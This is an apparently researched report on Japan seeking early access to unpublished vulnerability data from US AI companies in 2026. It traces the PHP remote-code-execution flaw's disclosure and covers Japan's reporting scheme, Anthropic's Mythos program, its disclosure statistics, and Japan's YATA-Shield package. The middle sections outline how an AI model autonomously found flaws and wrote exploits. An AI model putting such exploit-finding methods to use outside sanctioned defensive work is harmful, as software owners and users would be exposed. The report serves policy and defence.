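# Japan's request for early access to software vulnerability data from US AI companies

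## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

In early November 2026, during a surge of cyberattacks, Japan's government said it would seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI companies, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. On 6 November it announced an emergency cybersecurity package that included AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The companies had this data because their newest models had become very good at finding flaws in other people's software.

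A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner did not allow. Most are ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check input before using it. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A developer may know about a flaw for years before anyone works out how to exploit it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Until a patch exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, whether or not the software's maker knows about it.

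A flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, alarmed Japan in October 2026. It went through every stage from discovery to repair, and several of those stages went badly. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that, by some estimates, more than 70% of all websites use PHP.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

PHP caps the memory that each visitor's request may use. If a request hit that cap at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted the server's memory. On one common server setup, a stranger with no login could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, and could then run code of their choosing on the server. This is called remote code execution, and it is among the most serious kinds of flaw. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're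 Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, describes the flaw. A second, related flaw in how PHP recovers from errors went through the process alongside it.

Discovering the flaw took two years. In 2024 a developer under contract to the foundation saw the first signs of the memory problem while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. The security team thought an exploit was possible but found no concrete way to build one. Each fix it considered also had a drawback: one might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to take servers down, and another required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted over months, and the foundation calls the delay a structural failure. During this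 time a few developers knew that something was wrong, but everyone who ran the affected code was exposed and had no way to find out.

On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code through the flaw that required no special conditions. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported further attack routes on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. Since two parties reported the same flaw independently on the same day, a third could probably find it too, and would not be obliged to report it.

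Calif and OpenAI contacted PHP's developers privately. This is coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a software's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Posting the flaw on a public bug tracker instead "tells everyone about the bug before there's a fix" (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The deadline exists because a maker under no pressure may leave a flaw unfixed, as PHP's history after 2024 illustrates. After a private report, the finder and the maker's security staff know about the flaw, but the people running the software are as exposed as before.

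Next, somebody has to check whether the report is true. Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, explains that someone on the team tries to reproduce each report on test builds that catch memory errors before giving a verdict. AI helps sort the queue, but a person sets the severity and writes or reviews every patch. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports that described no real vulnerability, repeated something already in the queue, or could not be reproduced. That is about seven closed for each one published, with a backlog still waiting. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. An unchecked list of suspected flaws from an AI model is therefore much less useful than a list somebody has checked.

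A confirmed flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalog that gives each flaw a single name, so that warnings and scanning tools in different countries refer to it the same way. The memory flaw became CVE-2026-109618. Designated numbering authorities assign the numbers, and the PHP Group has issued its own since 2019. Projects that rely on the code-hosting site GitHub for their numbers can wait weeks, according to Daubois.

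The number usually comes with a severity score on a scale that runs to 10. The same flaw can receive different scores, so they are less exact than they look. PHP's developers scored the memory flaw at 9.2, while the US national vulnerability database gave it 9.8 under an older version of the scale, according to FORSMILE's *【緊急】PHP CVE-2026-109618・CVE-2026-109619* (2026), a post on a Japanese technical blog.

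The patch took until October. Before releasing it, PHP's developers gave it in confidence to distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own customers, so that those customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. This is sensible, but it also means that many more people know about the flaws before the release. Two days before the planned release, at around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers started circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work, and copies continued to spread after Calif deleted it.

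PHP's developers announced a release for the following day, a day earlier than planned. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that they told users to prepare but did not reveal what the flaws were or which versions had them, and that they reserved the right to release the fix sooner if details leaked. According to the foundation, the distributor Chainguard broke the agreement early on 21 October by publishing software containing the fix while everyone else was still waiting for theirs. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

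An early fix can do harm because a patch in effect describes the flaw it corrects. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them and work out what the old code got wrong. This is possible even when the patch comes only in compiled form, the machine-readable version that people cannot easily read, and the foundation complained of exactly this in Chainguard's case. Once a patch is published, people who have not installed it are in more danger than they were the day before, because attackers can use what it reveals against them. Kawaguchi (川口, 2026) said in *大量パッチ時代の脆弱性対応*, a talk on handling vulnerabilities in an age of mass patching, that the gap between publication and working attack code used to be days to weeks and had now effectively vanished.

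The patches came out on 21 October with a public advisory explaining the danger and how to update. Within hours, Amazon saw attackers using exploit code, according to FORSMILE's summary of the company's findings. Amazon's decoy servers had also recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Amazon could not tell whether the attempts it saw had succeeded. Either someone outside the group that knew about the flaw had found it or someone inside had leaked it, so secrecy was protecting people less than the group thought. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to deal with them.

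The last step is installing the fix, which depends on people who may never have heard of the flaw. InfoQ reported that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived. Many in Japan simply took services offline. The finance and health ministries suspended parts of their websites, MUFG Bank stopped some online applications, and West Japan Railway reported that about 60 of its group's sites were down, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported in Japan* (2026). The government had received no reports of damage by 22 October.

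Some systems will probably never get the patch. PHP's developers no longer issue regular updates for versions before 8.2, though they offered limited stopgaps for a few of the older ones. Greig reports that 5.1 million internet addresses run PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions past the end of support. Greig also cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable systems might stay unpatched. PHP is also built into other products, whose owners have to wait for the makers to supply a fix. By 29 October researchers had reported traces of successful break-ins through one firewall product, in which attackers combined the PHP flaw with another in the Linux operating system. JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response center, passed these reports on to Japanese users in a public warning, *PHPにおける複数の脆弱性（CVE-2026-109618、CVE-2026-109619）に関する注意喚起* (2026).

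Even those who had updated immediately had to update again. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers released patches on 19 November for seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete.

### Japan's own reporting channel

The finders of the PHP flaws knew whom to contact, but often a finder does not, or the software's maker does not reply. Several countries therefore have a go-between. Japan's is the Information Security Early Warning Partnership, which has run since July 2004 under notices from the economy ministry, according to IPA's quarterly report on the scheme, *ソフトウェア等の脆弱性関連情報に関する届出状況* (2026). It covers software widely used in Japan and websites aimed mainly at people there.

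*Information Security Early Warning Partnership*, from the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), describes the procedure. A finder reports a flaw to IPA. If the flaw is in a software product, IPA passes the report to the Japan Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (JPCERT/CC), which contacts the maker. The maker checks whether the flaw is real, prepares a remedy and agrees a publication date with JPCERT/CC. As a guideline, that date is 45 days after JPCERT/CC first tries to contact the maker, but the maker can ask for more time. The flaw and its remedy are then published on Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), a portal run jointly by IPA and JPCERT/CC. Until then, IPA asks the finder not to disclose the flaw, and the maker has to keep the details from unrelated third parties. A maker that wants to warn its users before publication contacts JPCERT/CC first.

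When a flaw is in a website, IPA writes to the operator directly and seeks a repair within about three months. The operator doesn't have to publish anything, which makes sense because visitors have no patch to install.

The scheme is voluntary. Kawaguchi, an information analyst at IPA, describes it as a joint effort by government and industry rather than a system set up by law. JPCERT/CC's leverage over a slow maker is therefore mostly the threat of publication. If JPCERT/CC and the maker cannot agree, a committee can review the case, hear the maker and decide to publish anyway. If JPCERT/CC cannot reach a maker at all, the maker's name may be published with an appeal for contact details. A year after JPCERT/CC first tried to contact the maker, the finder can ask IPA to withdraw its request to keep the flaw confidential and then publish alone.

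In the second quarter of 2026, IPA received 182 reports about software products and 65 about websites. Software reports exceeded 100 for the fourth consecutive quarter. These numbers are not very large; PHP's security team handled 121 reports for one language in three and a half months. But people handle the reports one at a time, and Kawaguchi warned that a large number of AI findings could leave IPA and JPCERT/CC unable to function. Kawaguchi also expected AI testing to begin with the products that dominate in the US and Europe, so software used only in Japan might have to wait. If that is right, even many findings from American companies would leave out much of the software Japanese organizations use.

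JVN's companion database, JVN iPedia, lists many more flaws for Japanese readers, including entries translated from the US national database. IPA (2026) counted 290,167 entries in it at the end of June 2026. These flaws are already public, most have remedies, and anyone can read the entries.

IPA is a public agency under the economy ministry and recently began calling itself the Innovation Platform Agency in English. Besides taking reports, it is required by a 2025 cybersecurity law to sort and analyze information that the government collects. According to EconoTimes' *Japan Plans AI Cybersecurity Team After Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced in October 2026 a team of ethical hackers who would test systems with AI and simulated attacks, with plans to base the team at IPA. Finders send their reports to IPA rather than to the National Cybersecurity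 Office (NCO, 国家サイバー統括室), a Cabinet Secretariat body set up in 2025 that is closer to the prime minister. The NCO coordinates cybersecurity across the ministries and collects their warnings and contact points in one place.

### Model access and vulnerability data

News reports about Japan and the US AI companies often fail to distinguish model access from vulnerability data. Model access is permission to run a restricted AI model on one's own systems or code. Vulnerability data is information about specific flaws, such as the product affected, the defect, its severity and how to reduce the risk. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes an offer of model access, in which Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators would get early use of a cybersecurity model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, and of CodeMender, a tool that helps find and repair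 flaws. The November request was for vulnerability data, and 东方财富网's *因风险不断上升 日本据悉希望美国科技公司共享未公开的软件漏洞* (2026), a Chinese newswire item from the day before the package, specified flaws that were not yet public.

In 2026, PHP's developers scanned the language with Claude Mythos, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic. They later used Daybreak Red, the most restricted tier of OpenAI's cybersecurity program, to check incoming reports. The PHP Foundation credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact of the memory flaw clear, so the developers still needed other people's findings even with access to a very strong model.

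If a government has access to a model, its staff must choose what to examine, get the code, run the search and confirm the results, and they don't learn what the model's developer has found elsewhere. Receiving vulnerability data instead spares them that work, but they learn only about the flaws on the list, most of which will be in products that somebody else has to patch. Until a patch is available, they can disconnect an affected system, filter its traffic or watch its logs for signs of a break-in. Sharing the data with them also increases the number of people who could leak it.

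## April 2026: US AI companies come to hold large numbers of unpatched flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them. The company said it did not plan to release the model publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already used the model for several weeks to search other people's software and had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical. So when it announced the model, Anthropic already held a lot of the vulnerability data that Japan would ask for in November.

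Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If this is right, any company that builds a comparably strong model can find a similar number of flaws as soon as it starts looking.

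### How Anthropic searched for flaws

A small team ran the searches, mostly on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, gave the model a paragraph of instructions essentially asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a bug, with steps to reproduce it, or said it had found nothing.

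The team ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file, so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. Beforehand, the model rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles data from the internet might get a 5. At the end, another copy read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and mattered to more than a handful of users.

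The researchers focused on memory errors, such as October's PHP flaw. Testing tools can detect these errors while a program runs, which makes false alarms easy to rule out. Anthropic's reported accuracy rates may therefore not apply to logic errors, which are harder to confirm automatically.

The model found flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video-processing software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. They also described a flaw in a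 program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but did not name the program because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

Anthropic held the model back because it could exploit such flaws. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, went to bed, and had a working exploit in the morning.

### What the best-known figures count

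Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. News reports about Mythos often repeat the figure of 271, but these flaws aren't part of any stock of unpatched flaws because Mozilla fixed them all.

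The 181 exploits also concern Firefox, but an older version and different flaws. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla had patched all of them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues then had Mythos Preview try to exploit them, and it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The figure counts successful attempts, so one flaw could account for many of them. The tests left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines the damage a malicious page can do, so these exploits would not necessarily have worked against an ordinary user. Mythos Preview separately wrote a browser exploit that got past the sandbox.

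As of 7 April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched. The figure covers all of the model's findings, which Carlini and colleagues elsewhere call "potential vulnerabilities". Anthropic had people check the most severe findings before it reported them, and at that point the researchers could give results for only 198 manually reviewed reports out of thousands of findings. Most software makers had probably not patched their flaws because nobody had told them yet. The 99% therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's queue of findings still to be checked and reported, not slow repairs. An outside government could not get the data in that queue anywhere else.

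### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access and could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) fed into the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

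Anthropic's published terms required little sharing. Partners were to exchange information and best practices "to the extent they’re able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. At first the findings stayed inside the program and partners passed them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In May Anthropic began to let partners share them more widely, including with the media and the public, as long as they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure, though partners could still keep their findings to themselves. Quartz (2026) reported that US congressman Gottheimer encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to do something similar.

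By 22 May, about six weeks in, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare could fix these itself, and a foreign government would have had little use for most of them because they were in one company's private code. It would have had more use for information about flaws in widely used open-source software and commercial products.

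In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among the new members and, citing the Financial Times, also names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. Japanese organizations gained access to restricted US models between May and September.

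A stronger model, Mythos 5, soon followed the preview. In mid-June the US government placed export controls on it and on a sister model, Fable 5, then lifted them on 30 June. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in early July that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned Anthropic that the controls could return. Foreign users now had reason to think that they could lose model access at short notice, whereas a list of flaws cannot be taken back once they have received it.

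Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). By October it was offering a further successor, Mythos 5.1, through a program for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program, which has three levels of access. Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access level. The company's generally available models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, still block most security work.

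### More reports than maintainers can handle

While its partners ran their own searches, Anthropic kept scanning open-source software itself and had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. Many of these projects depend on volunteer maintainers, who look after the code and review changes to it. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

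In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It said the number was low because most of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they had too much work. It knew of another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity that it hadn't reported yet. Only Anthropic and its reviewers were certain to know about those, so the maintainers could not begin to fix them.

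Companies that scan their own code can patch flaws much more easily, because they don't have to convince an outsider that a bug is real or wait for a volunteer to find time to fix it. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic scanning tool that ran on a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic tracks the flaws it finds in open-source software on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the first count, which was 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported more than three times as many flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

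| Stage | Findings at 2 November 2026 | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw from Anthropic's models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
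| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, leaving 4,458 reported findings without a known patch. The number of open flaws is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. However, the dashboard doesn't track how many users have installed the patches.

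A second group of flaws had not reached maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent out only 1,862 through this reviewed route. It was holding back fewer flaws than the difference of about 4,100, because the confirmed findings include duplicates of known bugs. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that it has many confirmed flaws it has not reported because it lacks the capacity.

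Tens of thousands more candidates have had no outside review. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gives them the most serious-looking findings first. The backlog is also growing much faster than anyone can review it. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Within a month, the number of candidates had risen by almost 9,000 and the number reviewed by a few hundred.

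The affected software is widely used. The flaws that already have public entries include some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers; the database PostgreSQL; the web server nginx; and OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Japanese ministries and companies use all of these.

Anthropic has tried several ways to ease the load on maintainers. It includes a suggested patch with a report where it can, and agrees on a pace before sending many findings to one project. It also lets maintainers sign up to receive the model's reports without waiting for human review. *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's page for that service, recommends it only to projects that already keep up with their verified reports, and says that many projects do not. When Anthropic (2026) announced a wider security effort in October, it said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

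### Doubts about the numbers

Nearly all of these counts come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in people believing that its models are powerful. The severity ratings are the least reliable part. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases, and projected from this that the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed a larger sample of 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be that severe, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic published these numbers itself and lowered its forecast of high or critical flaws from the model's count of 6,202 to about 3,900.

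"Confirmed" flaws also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer probably won't fix because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though it lags behind. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company reduced its count of reported flaws between October and November after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

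The security company VulnCheck examined the dashboard nearly three weeks after its launch and found that it listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories. The dashboard had not changed since the first day. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline for publication without appearing, and another 168 would reach it within a month. VulnCheck questioned whether the company would follow its policy. The dashboard has since grown a great deal, with 733 identifiers issued by November. But that month Anthropic acknowledged that it still had high and critical flaws past 90 days that it had not made public, and gave their maintainers 30 more days.

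Anthropic's claims are hard to dismiss entirely as marketing, though. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Quartz noted that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks publicly credited the model with finding flaws faster than their normal processes could have. Anthropic also publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them earlier. Until then, outsiders can't use it to judge whether the finding is real or serious.

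### Who hears about a flaw first

Anthropic's rules cover flaws that it finds in open-source software and in commercial software that it has permission to examine. A human security researcher normally confirms the finding. Anthropic then tells the maintainer privately, labels the report as the work of AI and starts the countdown to publication. If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator, the job that JPCERT/CC does in Japan. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about the flaw's severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view.

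For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for high or critical flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company will go to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30, and will hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Its target for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for two more weeks, and Anthropic will negotiate longer schedules for systems that are slow to update, such as critical infrastructure.

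The reason for the change is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. The 90-day custom assumed that a second person was unlikely to find the same bug in the meantime, but Anthropic now sees this happen more and more often. In August, for example, a security firm and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw on the same day. Shorter deadlines will help the public learn of flaws sooner, but Anthropic concedes that they also put more pressure on the same overworked maintainers.

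Governments have no separate step in this sequence, so a ministry that runs the affected software would normally learn about the flaw at publication, along with everyone else. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows the company to depart from its timetable for compelling security reasons, but does not commit it to telling any government early.

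Other American companies were in a similar position. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to approved users. According to another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), OpenAI rated a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability on its own risk scale in early September, and Google restricted its Gemini cybersecurity model to vetted defenders the same week. OpenAI had started finding flaws in other people's products before 2026. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which introduced the company's disclosure rules, mentioned zero-days that OpenAI's systems had already uncovered.

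Those rules date from September 2025 and are looser than Anthropic's. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system, and OpenAI then contacts the maker privately. It sets no fixed deadline and usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker isn't dealing with it properly.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also allows the company, in certain circumstances, to give information about a flaw to computer emergency response teams, the US agency CISA and similar bodies outside the United States, even if the maker has not agreed. Japan's JPCERT/CC and IPA would both seem to qualify. However, OpenAI does not define the circumstances, and the policy gives nobody a right to the information.

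## May to September 2026: Japan obtains access to restricted US models

Through the spring and summer of 2026, Japan's government mainly sought access to the new models rather than to the flaws they had already found. It started with the banks on 24 April, when the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who also oversees financial services, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the NCO, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the heads of the three megabanks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho). Katayama proposed a working group that "one might call a Japanese version of Project Glasswing", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Glasswing's members had access to Mythos, but no Japanese bank was yet known to have it.

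Katayama put finance first because banks' systems are tightly connected and work in real time, so an attack on one bank can quickly spread to the markets. The megabanks said they already dealt with attacks and patches every day, but that no single bank could work out how much worse the new threat was. When asked whether Japan would try to restrict such models, Katayama doubted that anyone could, since a future model might be as freely available as Linux. Katayama wanted banks to patch flaws sooner after learning of them. Access to the models would help a bank do this only for software it could examine itself.

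### Bessent's promise

Katayama met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan on 11 and 12 May. Bessent said the Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript for 12 May. Katayama told reporters that the US side was moving towards sharing what it had learned from the companies. The offer was to share information between governments, and Katayama did not say whether it would include specific software flaws.

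Bessent had also promised access to Mythos itself. On 22 May Katayama said that Bessent had told the Japanese side to expect it within about two weeks, and had repeated the intention to the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript for that day, the promise covers only Japan's government and financial sector. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* described it more broadly, as access for the government and "Japanese companies", but what followed was closer to Katayama's version.

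Meanwhile Takaichi had ordered a package of measures to protect critical infrastructure and to find and remove vulnerabilities, as The Star's *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures* (2026) reported on 13 May. The next day the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a blueprint for the package in an annex to its cybersecurity headquarters' *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (2026), a set of proposals on national security and growth. The party cited forecasts that anyone would be able to download a model as good as Mythos within months. It wanted Japan to have access as a country to Mythos and later models, including previews, so that the country could prepare before attackers had them.

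### Project YATA-Shield

The government adopted its package, Project YATA-Shield, on 18 May at the first meeting of ministries and agencies on the subject. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the package covered operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and also refers to the sacred Yata mirror, which is associated with accurate reflection.

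The package had nine measures, five on finding and fixing flaws and four on the organizations that have to install the fixes. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's outline, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists them briefly. The LDP's blueprint has almost the same list with more detail. The table draws on both documents and on the government's later AI plan.

| Measure | What it involves | What it mainly concerns |
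|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies | Gathering information and working with those who have the models | Models, possibly flaws found |
| Warning to software makers | Finding flaws with AI before and after release, and getting patches to customers sooner | Flaws found, patching |
| Technical support from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Evaluating advanced models and writing safety guidelines | Models |
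| Technology development | Building AI tools that find and correct flaws | Models |
| Stronger cyber defense using advanced AI | Using the models in defense, a job the LDP gave to the defense ministry | Models |
| Warning to infrastructure operators | Getting the basics right and preparing for many more patches | Patching |
| Early action in finance, then in other sectors | Extending the banks' working group to other industries | Patching, later models |
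| Training | Courses and exercises for security staff | Staff for patching and response |
| Government systems | Audits and faster patching in ministries and agencies | Patching |

None of the nine measures expressly called for an AI company to share flaws it had not yet published, though the first came closest. In the LDP's version, the NCO was to lead that measure and its purpose was "information gathering", which could cover almost anything a company might share. The second left the search for flaws to the software's makers, which makes sense where a maker has a capable model and the staff to use it. The final nine omit a separate measure the LDP had proposed for local governments' systems, although the warning to infrastructure operators also covered local governments.

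The NCO and eight other government bodies issued that warning the same day. The NCO's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026) asked senior managers to treat security as a necessary investment and to take charge of it personally. Most of the advice would have been good before Mythos: knowing what equipment an organization has, limiting who can log in, keeping backups and watching the logs. The NCO also pointed to US guidance on keeping essential services running while cut off from outside networks, and on repairing compromised systems before reconnecting them.

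The part about AI told operators to assume that people would find many more flaws, and find them faster. Operators were to review known flaws they had left unpatched, actively look for information about new ones, and decide in advance who could approve an urgent patch. Since they might have to deal with many flaws at once, they were to rank them by severity, likelihood of attack and effect on the business. These steps prepare operators to act when a patch comes out, but do little about the flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone.

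The warning also said that operators would report attacks and early signs of them to the NCO through their ministries, and that the NCO would combine the reports and pass on what others needed. So the government already had a channel it could have used to send vulnerability data to operators, but it had no agreement with the US companies to supply that data.

Each ministry then passed the warning on to the industries it oversees. On 28 May, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (2026) reminded operators in a briefing, *ＡＩ性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について*, that a network without an internet connection is not necessarily safe.

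The financial sector moved faster, taking two steps that did not require access to a model. On 20 May the working group, whose members included Anthropic's Japanese unit, discussed deliberately shutting down financial systems during an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. Two days later the Financial Services Agency asked institutions to prepare for many patches in a short time and listed a shutdown as an option if other measures failed.

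### OpenAI and Anthropic admit Japanese institutions

OpenAI was the first to provide access. On 29 May, after meeting its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, Katayama announced that some Japanese financial institutions had received access to GPT-5.5 to help them prevent cyberattacks. The day before, the Nikkei newspaper had reported that all three megabanks were expected to get OpenAI's latest model. MUFG and Mizuho declined to comment, and Katayama did not name the institutions, according to Kihara's Reuters report, *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says*. The report calls the model GPT-5.5, but the banks probably received the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber.

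Anthropic followed on 2 June by expanding Project Glasswing to organizations in more than 15 countries. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Katayama called reporters together at about 10:30 that night and confirmed that the new members included some Japanese financial institutions. On 5 June, Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the Japanese government was also included.

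It is less certain when anyone in Japan began using Mythos. Admission came on 2 June, but new members first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so use may have started later. Two weeks after admission, Katayama said that Japan was still setting up a testing environment. Reports from early June that Japan had "gained access" probably meant only that it had permission to use Mythos.

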